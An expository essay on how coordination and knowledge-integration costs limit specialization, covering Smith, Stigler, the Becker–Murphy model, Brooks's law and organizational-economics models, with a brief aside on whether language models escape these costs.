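# How coordination and knowledge-integration costs limit the division of labor

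## Adam Smith's limit on specialization and what it leaves out

The division of labor is the splitting of work into parts that different people do. Each worker specializes, concentrating on a narrower set of tasks or body of knowledge and relying on others for the rest. The idea has been central to economics since 1776, when Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with a chapter, *Of The Division of Labor*, that credited it with the greatest gains in labor productivity.

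Adam Smith held that the number of customers limits how far people can specialize. Some later economists have proposed another limit, the cost of fitting specialists' work together. More customers and cheaper transport relax Smith's limit, but they do little for a team whose members cannot follow one another's work.

### Why dividing work raises output

Smith counted about eighteen operations in making a pin. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, others cut it, point it and grind the top to take the head, and even putting the pins into their paper is a separate trade. He had seen a small workshop where ten men shared these operations and made about twelve pounds of pins a day, or some 48,000 pins, which is 4,800 per man. Smith thought a man working alone, without training in the trade, might not make one pin a day and certainly not twenty. Even at twenty a day, the gain would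 be 240-fold. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because the lone man is also untrained and Smith was guessing at his output.

Smith's figures for nails isolate the effect of practice better, because a nail-maker does the whole job, from bellows to hammer. A blacksmith who has never made nails turns out two or three hundred bad ones in a day, and one who makes them occasionally manages eight hundred or a thousand. Smith had seen boys under twenty, who had never done any other work, make over 2,300. His second cause was the time saved by not switching between kinds of work. A weaver who also keeps a small farm has to walk between loom and field, and dawdles a little before starting again. The third cause was machinery, because people who give their whole attention to one simple operation tend to find an easier way of doing it. Smith's example was a boy who had to open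 and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that he could go and play.

Modern economists put more weight on learning. Becker and Murphy (1994) point out in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that a surgeon operates better than a doctor who operates only occasionally, partly from practice and partly because surgical knowledge is worth more to someone who uses it every day. Suppose two skills take a thousand hours each to learn. Two people who both learn both skills spend four thousand hours in training. If each learns only one, they spend two thousand hours in total, and each uses their skill twice as much. The saving does not require any difference in talent, and it grows with the amount there is to learn. For a chemist or a lawyer, it probably matters much more than the time saved by not walking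 from loom to field.

### The extent of the market

All of this gives people a reason to specialize further, but Smith argues that the extent of the market limits how far they can go. A specialist makes far more of one thing than one household can use and has to sell the rest. The extent of the market is the number of people, or the amount of demand, that a specialist can serve. Smith makes this argument in the third chapter of his book, which Econlib has online as *The Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*.

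The chapter's best example is a nailer in the Scottish Highlands. He would make 300,000 nails a year, working three hundred days at a thousand nails a day, but the district around him would not buy even one thousand in that time. It would take more than three hundred such districts to keep him busy, so the Highlands have no nailers. The country blacksmith makes the nails, along with everything else made of iron, and the country carpenter is also the joiner, wheelwright, cabinet maker and wagon maker. A porter cannot make a living in a village. On the remotest farms, every farmer has to be butcher, baker and brewer for his own family.

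The size of a market depends as much on distance as on population. Smith reckoned that six or eight men with a ship could carry two hundred tons of goods between London and Leith, Edinburgh's port, and back in about the time it would take a hundred men with fifty wagons and four hundred horses by road. W. Playfair, who edited the book in 1805, thought a wagon could carry twice what Smith allowed, which would halve the gap but still leave it very large. Cheap water transport lets a specialist reach more customers, and Smith used this to explain why trades first divide and improve along coasts and navigable rivers.

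Smith also observed that farm work resists division because ploughing, sowing and reaping come at different seasons. A man who only reaped would be idle for most of the year, however much corn the country bought, so even for Smith the size of the market was never quite the only limit. He thought this difficulty might explain why farming does not always improve as fast as manufacturing, and he noted that Polish corn was as cheap as French corn of the same quality, although France was much richer. But he left this exception out of his chapter on the extent of the market.

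### Stigler's puzzle

The American economist George Stigler pointed out that Smith's claim seems to imply that every industry should end with a single firm. If a larger output always allows a finer division of labor, and a finer division always lowers cost, then the biggest firm is the cheapest producer and can undersell its rivals or buy them up. Yet many industries have plenty of competitors. In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Stigler (1951) posed the dilemma that either monopoly is the normal state of industry or Smith's theorem is false or of little significance. He liked neither alternative. Most nineteenth-century economists had kept the theorem and ignored the difficulty. Alfred Marshall, who recast their theory, offered several solutions, including savings that are shared across an industry or region and that no single firm can capture.

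Stigler's own answer begins by taking the firm apart. A firm buys and stores materials, works them up, sells the product and gives credit to buyers, and each of these functions has its own costs. For some of them the cost per unit falls as output grows, and for others it rises. Invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Let q be a firm's output, and let packing cost 100/q per unit while everything else costs q per unit. The cost of a unit is then

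100/q + q,

which is lowest at q = 10, where it comes to 20, half of it for packing. The firm stays at ten units, although packing alone would be cheaper on a larger scale. Now let the industry consist of ten such firms. Someone who packed all hundred units could do it for 1 a unit, and it pays the firms to give up packing for themselves. The new packer has a monopoly at first, but cannot charge more than the 10 that the firms paid when they did the job in-house. If the industry had held only one firm, the packer would have had ten units to pack and no advantage to offer. So monopoly does not follow from Smith's theorem, and market size still matters, because it decides which functions can split off into trades of their own.

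The history of cotton machinery fits this account fairly well. Mills at first built and repaired machines in their own shops. Machine making later became a separate industry, and its firms gradually dropped sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When the cotton trade shrank in the 1920s, these firms took up new lines again, including oil burners and refrigerators. Stigler had weaker evidence for manufacturing in general. The share of listed American companies in which one plant's output was the next plant's material fell from 13.0 percent in 1919 to 10.0 percent in 1937. He conceded that such companies might still have produced a growing share of total output.

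Becker and Murphy object that a firm need not perform only one function. Suppose an industry has two firms and is too small to support a separate packing business. One firm could still pack for both at 5 a unit, instead of the 10 each now pays, and continue making its own ten units. If firms do not do this, the small amount of packing work cannot be the reason. The reason is presumably the trouble of depending on a competitor, such as agreeing on terms, waiting one's turn, and arguing over broken boxes.

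Another reply denies that there was ever a puzzle. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2006) argue in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* that Stigler confused the gains from specialization with the advantages of a large firm. The gains come from how each person uses limited time, and a hundred small workshops that trade with one another may divide labor as finely as one big factory. This seems right but incomplete, because trade between workshops has its own costs, which their alternative to Stigler's model includes. In that model, firms can make two inputs themselves, or specialize in one and buy the other. Part of whatever they buy is lost in transit, so perhaps nine of every ten units are usable. This loss represents the transaction cost. Specialization can be efficient when the loss is small, but firms may do better to make both inputs themselves when it is large, even if the number of customers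 is the same.

### The cost of fitting the parts together

The melted tenth is one example of a coordination cost, which is whatever people lose or spend in combining the work of different specialists: communication, mistakes, waiting, conflicts of interest. These costs are easy to miss in a pin factory, because the men work under one roof and whoever receives a piece of cut wire can see what it needs next. Smith did notice how many people it takes to make a finished article. A laborer's woolen coat requires a shepherd, a wool-comber, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver, besides the merchants and sailors who move the materials between them. But he listed these workers to show how well even a poor man lives in a rich country, and apart from the cost of transporting goods, he did not account for the cost of combining their work.

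Stigler came closer to recognizing coordination costs as a limit on specialization. He remarked that a firm that takes on more functions gives its managers more to coordinate, and he cited a survey of Lancashire textile firms in 1911. Firms that both spun and wove averaged 47,634 spindles, while firms that only spun averaged 68,055, as one would expect if combining the two trades kept a firm small. The loom counts showed the opposite pattern, though, and he called for much more study before anyone generalized. Stigler treated coordination as a burden inside the firm and a reason to hand work to outsiders. But the outsiders' work must still fit with the rest, so coordination costs can limit specialization itself. In Becker and Murphy's view, they usually do so before the size of the market does.

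Part of the cost has to do with knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that planners assume away the real problem, which is that no single person ever has all the facts a planner would need. Different people hold scattered and often contradictory pieces of that knowledge. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows of a machine that is not fully used. Hayek thought that prices solve most of this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

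It is less clear how far Hayek's argument applies to research. He made a partial exception for science, where he allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best knowledge available, though he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. He was mainly concerned with knowledge of particular times and places. Prices also provide less of the information people need in research than in the tin market. A manufacturer can respond to a change in the price of tin without knowing what caused it. A biologist who gets an analysis from a statistician usually needs to understand some of the reasoning behind it, because she can't tell from his fee whether his test suits her data.

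### Research and language models

Research is a sharp case because the stock of knowledge grows while a person's capacity to absorb it grows little, if at all. Smith had noted that science splits into branches like any other trade, but he saw only benefit in it. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) examines the drawback. Each generation of researchers has to learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything. As the findings pile up, newcomers must study for longer or choose a narrower field, and people with narrower fields depend more on each other. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. A writer in ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, describes a friend who took his doctorate in organic chemistry thirty-five years earlier, when examiners expected at least a passing acquaintance with the entire subject. The friend now considers attempting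 that folly. Jones's own example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did. The average number of inventors on American patents rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and it rose in all 36 technical categories. Cheaper travel and communication might also have enlarged teams, but Jones found that inventors who worked alone also became less likely to change fields from one patent to the next, which looks more like narrowing expertise.

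Artificial intelligence raises the same problem in a new form. A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Its weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, such as a question, some documents and its own notes. Many copies, or running instances, of a model can work at once, all with the same weights but each with its own context window. A model may also write out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before its answer. Since the training text can range over organic chemistry, patent law and statistics, a single model may store knowledge of more fields than any person could master, but this does not necessarily remove the need for coordination. A model can store two facts in its weights and still fail to combine them when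 a problem needs both. Work that is too large for one context window has to be divided among several copies, each of which will have read things the others have not. Would one system with broad knowledge, or many copies of it, escape the costs that limit human specialists, or meet them again elsewhere?

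## The Becker–Murphy model of specialization and coordination costs

How far coordination costs limit specialization depends on how fast they grow compared with the gains from dividing the work. Becker and Murphy modeled this comparison mathematically in a 1992 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Their model leaves out almost everything about real workplaces, but it shows when coordination costs, rather than the number of customers, set the limit.

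### A team that coordinates for free

Becker and Murphy model a single product that requires infinitely many small tasks, spread along a line from 0 to 1. They use a continuous line because people can nearly always split a job further. For example, some labor economists study only the supply of labor, and some of those study only the labor supply of married women. Every task must be done, and the slowest one limits output. A workshop that makes forty bicycle frames and thirty pairs of wheels a week can complete only thirty bicycles. Becker and Murphy say that they would reach similar conclusions if the tasks depended on one another much less strictly.

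A team of n workers splits the line equally, so each worker covers 1/n of the tasks. The workers start out identical and differ only in what they later learn. They can have different employers. For example, workers at a firm that supplies car doors to General Motors are part of the team that makes the car.

Workers divide their time between learning tasks and doing them. If a worker spends time L learning a task and time W doing it, the output of that task is

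d·H^γ·L^θ·W.

Here H is general knowledge, such as scientific principles, which makes any task easier to learn. The exponents θ (theta) and γ (gamma) set how much learning and general knowledge, respectively, raise output per hour, and d is a constant. Output is highest when learning takes up θ/(1 + θ) of the time, however many tasks the worker covers. L and W then both grow in proportion to the total time spent on the task, so output grows as that time raised to the power 1 + θ. If θ is 0.5, the worker should spend one third of the time learning, and doubling the total time yields about 2.8 times the output.

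Someone in a team of n people can give each task n times as much time as someone who does everything alone. The output of every task, and therefore of the product, is A·H^γ·n^(1+θ), where A gathers up the constants. Each member's share is

B = A·H^γ·n^θ.

With θ at 0.5, four people who work together each produce twice as much as a person working alone, and a hundred people each produce ten times as much. Each new member raises output per person, though by less than the one before, so the best team includes everyone in the market. In a market of N people, each covers 1/N of the tasks, and only a larger market would let them specialize further. Becker and Murphy reach Smith's limit here only by assuming that there are no coordination costs, however large the team.

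### Where the team stops growing

Suppose instead that each member bears a coordination cost C, which rises with the size of the team because larger teams leave more room for shirking, haggling and misunderstanding. What each member has left is

y = B(H, n) − C(n).

It pays to add specialists as long as one more raises B by more than C. The team should stop growing where the two increases are equal, unless it runs out of people first. For their work on growth, Becker and Murphy give the cost a definite form:

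y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β.

The number λ (lambda) is the level of coordination costs and β (beta) sets how fast they rise with team size. β has to be larger than θ, or the cost would never catch up with the gain. At the best team size, the two slopes match:

θ·A·H^γ·n^(θ−1) = β·λ·n^(β−1).

Solving for n gives

n* = (θ·A·H^γ / (β·λ))^(1/(β−θ)).

As a hypothetical example, let θ = 0.5, β = 1, A·H^γ = 10 and λ = 0.5. Then y = 10√n − 0.5n, and the formula gives n* = 100.

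| Team size | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

A market of a thousand people would have ten teams of a hundred. If the population doubled, there would be twenty such teams, and nobody's job would become any narrower. In a market of only forty people, all forty would join one team, and each would have about 43 left after coordination costs. They would all be better off if a forty-first person arrived, so here the size of the market limits the division of labor, as Smith argued.

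If λ halves to 0.25, perhaps because the telephone has arrived, the best team grows to 400 people and each member's net output doubles to 100. In the town of forty, the same change raises net output from about 43 to 53 but does not change anyone's job. Lower coordination costs therefore make jobs narrower only where those costs limit specialization, and a larger population does so only where market size is the limit.

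The formula also implies that, with these functions, coordination always uses a share θ/β of what the best team produces. That share is half at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, because when coordination gets easier, people take on more specialists until it uses the same share as before. A team that devotes half its effort to coordination is therefore not necessarily badly run, and better communication would not necessarily reduce the number of meetings.

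The opposite extreme is θ = 0, where time spent learning adds nothing to output. Nobody then gains from concentrating on fewer tasks, so any coordination cost makes a one-person team best. This case fits human beings poorly because they need years to learn a trade. It is closer to what people hope for from a language model already trained on every field.

### Knowledge and growth

In this model, an increase in general knowledge, H, leads to more specialization. If A·H^γ doubles from 10 to 20 and λ stays at 0.5, output per person after coordination costs rises from 50 to 150 in a team of 100. Expanding the team to 400 now raises it further, to 200. Specialization increases because H multiplies the return on learning a task, and people who concentrate on a few tasks benefit most from that.

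Becker and Murphy assume this effect. General knowledge might also help people manage without specialists, as a home medical guide does, and if that were its main effect, more knowledge would mean less specialization. They acknowledge that they need their assumption to explain why specialization has increased as countries have grown richer.

The history of the professions mostly supports Becker and Murphy's argument that specialization increases as knowledge grows. British civil engineers formed their society in 1818, mechanical engineers in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906. Probably no more than 15 percent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy were writing. But they note that American doctors specialize much more than doctors in Canada and Western Europe. Medical knowledge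 must be much the same in all these places, so it can't fully explain how much doctors specialize.

Causation also runs from specialization back to knowledge. In Becker and Murphy's growth model, whatever people produce and do not consume becomes the knowledge of the next period. They take γ to be less than one, because people can absorb only so much and each addition to knowledge is worth less than the last. Specialization partly makes up for this by letting people put what they know to use on fewer tasks. Once the team has adjusted to its best size, net output is proportional to

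H^(βγ/(β−θ)).

If the exponent is exactly one, which means βγ = β − θ, the return on new knowledge never falls and the economy can grow at a steady rate. With θ = 0.5 and β = 1, this requires γ = 0.5. If γ is lower, growth dies out, and if it is higher, growth keeps accelerating. Real economies would be unlikely to meet this condition exactly, so the model does little to explain steady growth.

The effect of λ is more robust. Lower coordination costs raise the value of a larger team, which raises the return on knowledge. Countries with stable and efficient laws should therefore grow faster as well as be richer. When economists divide growth among measured causes such as capital and labor, they do not count cheaper coordination separately, so its effect becomes part of the unexplained residual.

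### Doctors, historians and lawyers

Becker and Murphy's examples come mostly from the professions. Pediatricians would learn more about a childhood disease if they treated nothing else, but few do. Parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, so if pediatricians specialized this way, parents would have to take the child to several doctors, who would then have to share their findings. The exceptions are diseases that take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat, such as cancer and liver disease, where the gain from specialization outweighs the extra coordination.

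A historian who studied only the years from 1846 to 1849 would know them very well but would constantly need to consult colleagues about what came before and after. Historians avoid much of this by choosing longer, fairly self-contained periods. The example is convincing, but it doesn't quite fit the model. Becker and Murphy assume that every task depends equally on every other, and they consider this assumption innocuous. If it were true, it would not matter where historians drew their boundaries. In practice, well-chosen boundaries can reduce coordination costs without making anyone's field broader.

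Economists and lawyers can collaborate on the same questions, but a growing number of people take advanced degrees in both subjects instead. Fewer people combine economics with medicine, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment than a law degree. Broad training is thus a substitute for coordination, and how good a substitute it is depends on how much investment the second field requires.

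Becker and Murphy also expected workers to be less specialized in centrally planned economies, which suppress the markets and entrepreneurs that coordinate work elsewhere. They found no systematic evidence on workers in Eastern Europe that could test this prediction, but they found plenty of evidence that firms there were large and made far too many of their own supplies.

### The pin factory again

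Becker and Murphy use Smith's pin factory to challenge his claim that the size of the market limits the division of labor. Several factories made pins in the England of his day, and their workers could have specialized further if the factories had combined. If combining them would have cost more than it gained, then coordination costs, not the size of the market, limited specialization in the pin trade.

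There are other possible answers. The factories may have made pins of very different quality, or each may have served its own local market. Becker and Murphy acknowledge both possibilities but are skeptical of them, because Smith says nothing about quality and pins were cheap to ship.

A merger would have brought some gain in the workshop Smith saw, where ten men shared about eighteen operations. Kay (2019), in *Adam Smith and the Pin Factory*, quotes his remark that in some factories a different person performed each operation. Two workshops of ten men could have merged and divided the work in much the same way. It is harder to say what a factory that already had eighteen specialists would have gained from merging. In Becker and Murphy's model there is always a smaller task to split off, but a man who cuts wire cannot hand half of each cut to somebody else. If the gains from specialization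 had run out at eighteen operations, neither the size of the market nor coordination costs would have limited the division of labor.

The history of the pin trade does not settle the matter. Coordination costs did not keep every pin maker small. *More on Steam-Driven Pin Making in the 1770s* (2011), a post on the blog Adam Smith's Lost Legacy, describes a company with 24 benches for drawing pin wire. The Warmley works near Bristol, which opened in 1746, surpassed it and carried out the whole process from molten metal onward. Pin makers could also divide the work without merging. According to the Copper Development Association's *Some More About Pins*, the trade centered on the Birmingham district, where some firms made pins from start to finish and others sold the wire for someone else to work up. Since a team in Becker and Murphy's sense can include several firms, they should have asked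 why separate factories did not trade more half-made pins. Their argument shows that market size is not the only possible explanation, but they have no figures for what closer cooperation would have cost.

### Ten people with the same skill

Their argument from modern cities is better. In the numerical example, a market of a thousand people had ten teams of a hundred, and so ten people in every specialty. Real cities also have many people in the same specialty. A publisher can choose among many copy editors and translators with very similar skills, and the psychiatrists at one psychoanalytic institute look for patients in the same neighborhoods. If only a shortage of patients kept thirty pediatricians in one city from specializing further, they could divide the childhood diseases among themselves. Becker and Murphy conclude that market size cannot be the main limit on specialization where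 many people offer the same service, although it may well be in small towns and rural areas.

Becker and Murphy again concede that the facts could be interpreted differently, since people who seem to have the same skill may differ in quality or work in separate local markets within the city. But they point out that the evidence for Smith's view is just as open to reinterpretation. Cities may have more specialties than villages because city people live closer together and can coordinate more easily, not because there are more of them.

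Yang and Ng (1998), in *Specialization and Division of Labor*, recount a dispute over why physicians specialize more in large cities. The economist James Baumgardner's model attributed the pattern to larger populations, while Becker and Murphy attributed it to lower coordination costs. Counting specialties in large and small towns can't settle the dispute, because big cities have both more patients and shorter distances. Settling it would require a separate measure of coordination costs.

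The dispute is partly about what "the extent of the market" means. Yang and Ng note that economists may use the term for the number of people, the number of different goods, or the share of goods that people buy instead of making themselves. A new canal does not change the number of people in a country, but it leads them to buy more from one another. Smith would say that the canal has enlarged the market, while an economist using the Becker–Murphy model could say that it has lowered the cost of combining specialists' work.

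Becker and Murphy accept that cheaper transport contributed to the great rise in specialization over the last few centuries. They think that growing knowledge and cheaper coordination contributed far more, and that markets grew partly because these changes made larger teams worthwhile, which led people to look for larger markets. This is plausible, but it is their judgment, and they did not measure how much each factor contributed.

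### Yang and Borland's alternative

Xiaokai Yang and Jeff Borland's *A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth* (1991) extends the idea that specialization creates its own market, and explains growth by a division of labor that deepens over time. *Empirical Evidence for the Endogenous Growth Generated by Evolution* (Chen, Lin and Yang 1999) sets out the details of the model. Everyone wants the same range of goods and can either make or buy each one. As in de Fontenay and Hogendorn's model, some of what people buy is lost in transit, but here the share lost grows with the number of goods they trade, because they have to deal with partners farther away. Someone who trades n goods, selling one and buying the others, receives a fraction k/n of each purchase, where k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0.8, a person who trades two goods receives 40 percent of what she pays for, and one who trades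 four receives 20 percent.

At first everyone is self-sufficient, because people are not productive enough to bear such losses. Practice makes them more productive until they can afford to buy one good, which gives them more time to practice making the good they sell. They can then afford to buy another, and so on until everyone makes one good and buys the rest. Growth slows at first, speeds up as people specialize, and slows again once they can specialize no further. This sequence depends on the parameter values. If practice brings weaker returns, growth slows throughout, and if k is close to zero, people remain self-sufficient forever.

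Population hardly affects this process, except that there cannot be more professions than people. Three hundred people who each trade three goods form a hundred separate communities of three. As they specialize further, these communities merge into larger ones, and each specialist gains customers even though the population has not grown. The extent of the market is therefore as much a result of specialization as a limit on it.

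Becker and Murphy object that Yang and Borland leave out general knowledge, and that growth in their model must eventually slow because the gains from dividing labor run out. Yang and Ng credit Becker and Murphy with showing that specialization can increase when the population is fixed, but criticize them for not explaining how much people make for themselves or how many transactions they enter into. Yang was comparing a rival model with his own, but the criticism is fair, if limited. Self-sufficiency matters a great deal in a peasant economy but much less than general knowledge in research, so Becker and Murphy's model seems more useful for studying research.

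Chen and colleagues tested an implication of the Yang–Borland model, that the income gap between a country that industrializes early and one that industrializes later should first widen and then narrow. They report that more than 120 years of income data strongly support this. But they also say that the same pattern follows from a model by the economist Kelly, in which the gains come from large-scale production rather than specialization. The finding therefore only modestly supports Yang and Borland's explanation.

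### An assumed cost

The results of both models depend heavily on an assumed formula for the cost. Yang and Borland at least connect theirs to distance. In *Contracts and the Division of Labor* (2005), Acemoglu, Antràs and Helpman object that Becker and Murphy do not explain in detail how coordination costs arise or why they differ between societies and industries.

This is a serious objection, because the results are very sensitive to the formula. In the numerical example, β was 1, so each new member added the same amount to everyone's cost. That would be reasonable if every member had to keep in touch with every other. If the members found a way to limit these contacts, the cost might rise more slowly. With β at 0.75 and everything else unchanged, the best team has about 31,600 people instead of 100. Becker and Murphy give no reason to prefer one value to the other.

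The model can also become circular. If pediatricians do not divide up childhood diseases, an economist can say that coordination costs must be high, and if cancer specialists do divide up cancers, the economist can say that the gain must be large. Almost any division of labor will fit some choice of B and C. The theory becomes testable only when economists can observe the coordination cost, or a change in it, without inferring it from how specialized people are.

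Acemoglu and colleagues attribute part of the coordination cost to incomplete contracts. In their model, a firm divides a job among many workers, who have to put effort into things that are useful only to that firm. A contract can specify only some of this effort. The workers bargain over their pay afterward and receive only part of the value they add, so they put less effort into whatever the contract does not cover. The firm therefore gains less from a fine division of labor and chooses a coarser one. The problem is worse when the tasks depend heavily on one another, because each worker's pay then responds less to her own extra effort.

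Acemoglu and colleagues write the firm's profit as a benefit minus a cost C(N), where N is the division of labor. The benefit shrinks when contracts cover less, so poor contracts limit specialization even apart from the cost, which rises with N. They assume this cost and allow it to include coordination costs from outside their model. Their model explains conflicts of interest, but a better contract would do little to help an honest chemist and an honest statistician who misread each other's notes.

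## Why specialists are costly to coordinate

Even honest and hardworking specialists have to spend time telling one another what they are doing. Becker and Murphy included this time in their cost C, along with shirking and haggling, but did not model any of these separately. Other researchers have modeled them separately and give different reasons why the cost grows with the number of specialists.

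### The number of pairs

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that employed over a thousand people at its peak. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, attacked the habit of measuring jobs in man-months, which implies that twelve people can do in a month what one person does in a year. This is true of picking cotton, because the pickers don't need to talk to each other. Programmers do, and each new one also needs training in the technology and the plan. The cost of training grows in proportion to the number of workers, but the cost of talking can grow faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n workers form

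n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Two people form one pair, four form six, and a hundred form 4,950. Each person has n − 1 colleagues to deal with, so the cost per member rises roughly in line with team size, as it did in the numerical example of the Becker–Murphy model, where β was 1.

Suppose a program takes one person 100 days to write, and each member of a team must also spend one day with every other member. If n people split the work evenly, the job takes 100/n + (n − 1) days. One person needs 100 days, five need 24, ten need 19, twenty need 24, and forty need more than 41.

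Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," is about people who join partway through. Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification. In his example, three programmers have four months to finish a job, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine man-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two people working on the program. At the end of that month, seven man-months of work remain for five people, who would finish about 0.6 months sooner than the original three would have alone. Brooks argues that redividing the job and testing it for longer would use up this advantage. To do so, they would have to add three man-months of work, which is possible, but Brooks does not estimate how much they would add.

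The evidence from software projects is mixed. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews earlier research, including a study in which team size had a moderate negative influence on productivity. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that in open-source projects, output can grow faster than the team. Another study in the 2024 review also found this effect, but it was weaker in teams of more than ten.

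Part of the difficulty is deciding who belongs to an open-source team. A small core may write up to 90 percent of the code, while other people contribute only once. One study of 58 projects counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. By that measure, a project that attracts many people who each fix one small error will show falling output per member, even if nobody has trouble coordinating. The tools used to extract data from project histories can also affect the results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three studies of software development with four such tools, and found that the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study.

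A small team avoids most of the talking but may be too slow. OS/360 took about 5,000 man-years. Brooks imagined giving it to ten programmers who were seven times as productive as mediocre ones, and generously assumed that having less communicating to do would make them another seven times as productive. They would still have needed ten years. He preferred Harlan Mills's proposal to organize programmers like a surgical team, in which one person, the chief, designs and writes the program while the others test it, build tools and keep records. If the nine assistants in a team of ten deal only with the chief, there are nine working relationships instead of 45. The assistants are specialists, but very little of their work has to fit together except through the chief.

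Larger organizations can divide people into groups. If a hundred people form ten groups of ten, and each group sends one representative to deal with the other representatives, the number of pairs who must communicate falls from 4,950 to 495. This works only if most problems can be solved within a group and the representatives can explain the rest to each other.

Groups can also agree on an interface, a fixed arrangement for how their parts connect. Langlois (2005), in *The Secret Life of Mundane Transaction Costs*, describes a similar change in the American wheat trade. Farmers once shipped wheat in sacks, and buyers relied on each farmer's reputation. After the railroads came, grain elevators mixed wheat from many farms, so Chicago's grain exchange created standard grades and appointed inspectors. Buyers no longer had to know anything about the farmer. Setting up the grades was expensive,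 but traders could use them for every later shipment. An interface between programmers also replaces many conversations with one agreement, and it is more useful the more often they would otherwise have to talk.

### The time it takes to absorb a report

A report takes the same time to write whether one person or fifty people receive it, but every recipient has to read it. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) base their theory in *The Firm as a Communication Network* on the time people need to absorb what others send them. People can reduce this time by specializing in one type of information, as an accountant learns to read balance sheets quickly. But the accountant then has to report to someone else, who needs time to absorb the report.

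Suppose a decision requires a sales report and an engineering report, and a generalist needs an hour to read each. Two generalists working separately average one decision an hour between them. If they specialize, each can read her own type of report in half an hour, but one must then pass her findings to the other, who makes the decision. If the decision-maker needs ten minutes to understand the findings, the pair can make a decision every forty minutes. If she needs forty minutes, they can make one every seventy minutes, and they would do better as generalists. Sending the findings faster would not help, because the delay is in understanding them.

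Each additional specialist produces another report that somebody has to absorb. Bolton and Dewatripont find that efficient networks are centralized and that people delegate tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded. This result depends on the organization's goal. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, explain that in Bolton and Dewatripont's model new data arrive all the time and the aim is to process as much as possible. In an earlier model by Roy Radner, the aim is to finish one batch quickly, so even the top manager reads some of the raw data instead of waiting idly for reports.

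### Following a plan or adjusting to events

People can avoid much of this communication by following a plan. If all the groups designing a camera keep to the original drawings, the parts should fit together. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, cite a case from Kodak in which each group began with the same basic design but made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, and the parts no longer fitted.

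Dessein and Santos model the choice between following a plan and adapting to local conditions. Each task has a main action, which should suit conditions that only the worker in charge of the task can see. It also has a supporting action for every other task, which should match that task's main action. Losses grow with the square of any mismatch. Workers tell one another about their conditions, but each message gets through only with probability p, and the sender never learns whether it did.

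Let m be the number of tasks and t the number that each worker does. Let r be the importance of responding to local conditions and c the importance of coordination. When conditions turn out differently from what everyone expected, a worker should adjust the main action by only a fraction of the difference:

r / [r + c(m − t)(1 − p)].

The term m − t is the number of tasks that other people do, and an unexpected change might disrupt any of them. With twelve tasks, r = 3, c = 1 and no communication, a worker who does one task should adjust by about 21 percent of the difference. A worker with six tasks should adjust by 33 percent, and one who does all twelve can adjust fully. Specialists therefore have to ignore much of what they know about their own tasks, because acting on it would disrupt their colleagues' work.

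This matters more when local conditions vary more. The average loss per task from poor adaptation and coordination is r times the variance of local conditions, times the share of the adjustment that the worker does not make. If the variance is 2, the loss is about 4.7 with one task per worker and 4 with six. Broader jobs then save about 0.7 per task and would be worthwhile even if they raised labor costs by 0.5. If the variance is 0.2, they save only 0.07, so with the same increase in labor costs it would be better to specialize.

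The main result is that specialization falls as local conditions become more variable or as responding to them becomes more important, and rises when narrow jobs save more labor. This assumes that all workers have the same aim and the same number of tasks, that conditions vary independently across tasks, and that people coordinate their own tasks perfectly. The last assumption is optimistic, since a person with six tasks can easily forget how one affects another.

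In the Becker–Murphy model, higher coordination costs always reduce specialization. Dessein and Santos show that greater dependence between tasks can instead lead an organization to give up adapting and specialize fully. Their model explains why assembly lines are so specialized even though their tasks depend heavily on one another. Workers there follow a detailed script, so they don't need to talk.

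Lower communication costs can also make jobs broader, because it becomes worthwhile to respond to local conditions that the organization previously ignored. In one of Dessein and Santos's examples, which has twelve tasks, a fall in communication costs increases each worker's tasks from one to six. Costs have to fall by nearly another 30 percent before jobs begin to narrow again. Dessein and Santos also cite a study of 197 work units in an employment agency, where units with more uncertain work relied more on meetings and less on rules. The study supports the link between uncertainty and communication, but it doesn't show how specialized the workers were.

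### Specialized languages

A message can also fail because the sender and receiver use words differently. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006) attribute part of the disaster to incompatible "codes", their term for specialized technical languages. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army did not, so the Army pilots did not think a rule about aircraft in the zone applied to them.

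Such codes exist because they save time within a group. In Crémer and colleagues' model, a salesman describes a customer's problem to an engineer, and the two can learn only a limited number of words. A word may cover several problems, and the more it covers, the longer the engineer must search for the right one. The best code therefore has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

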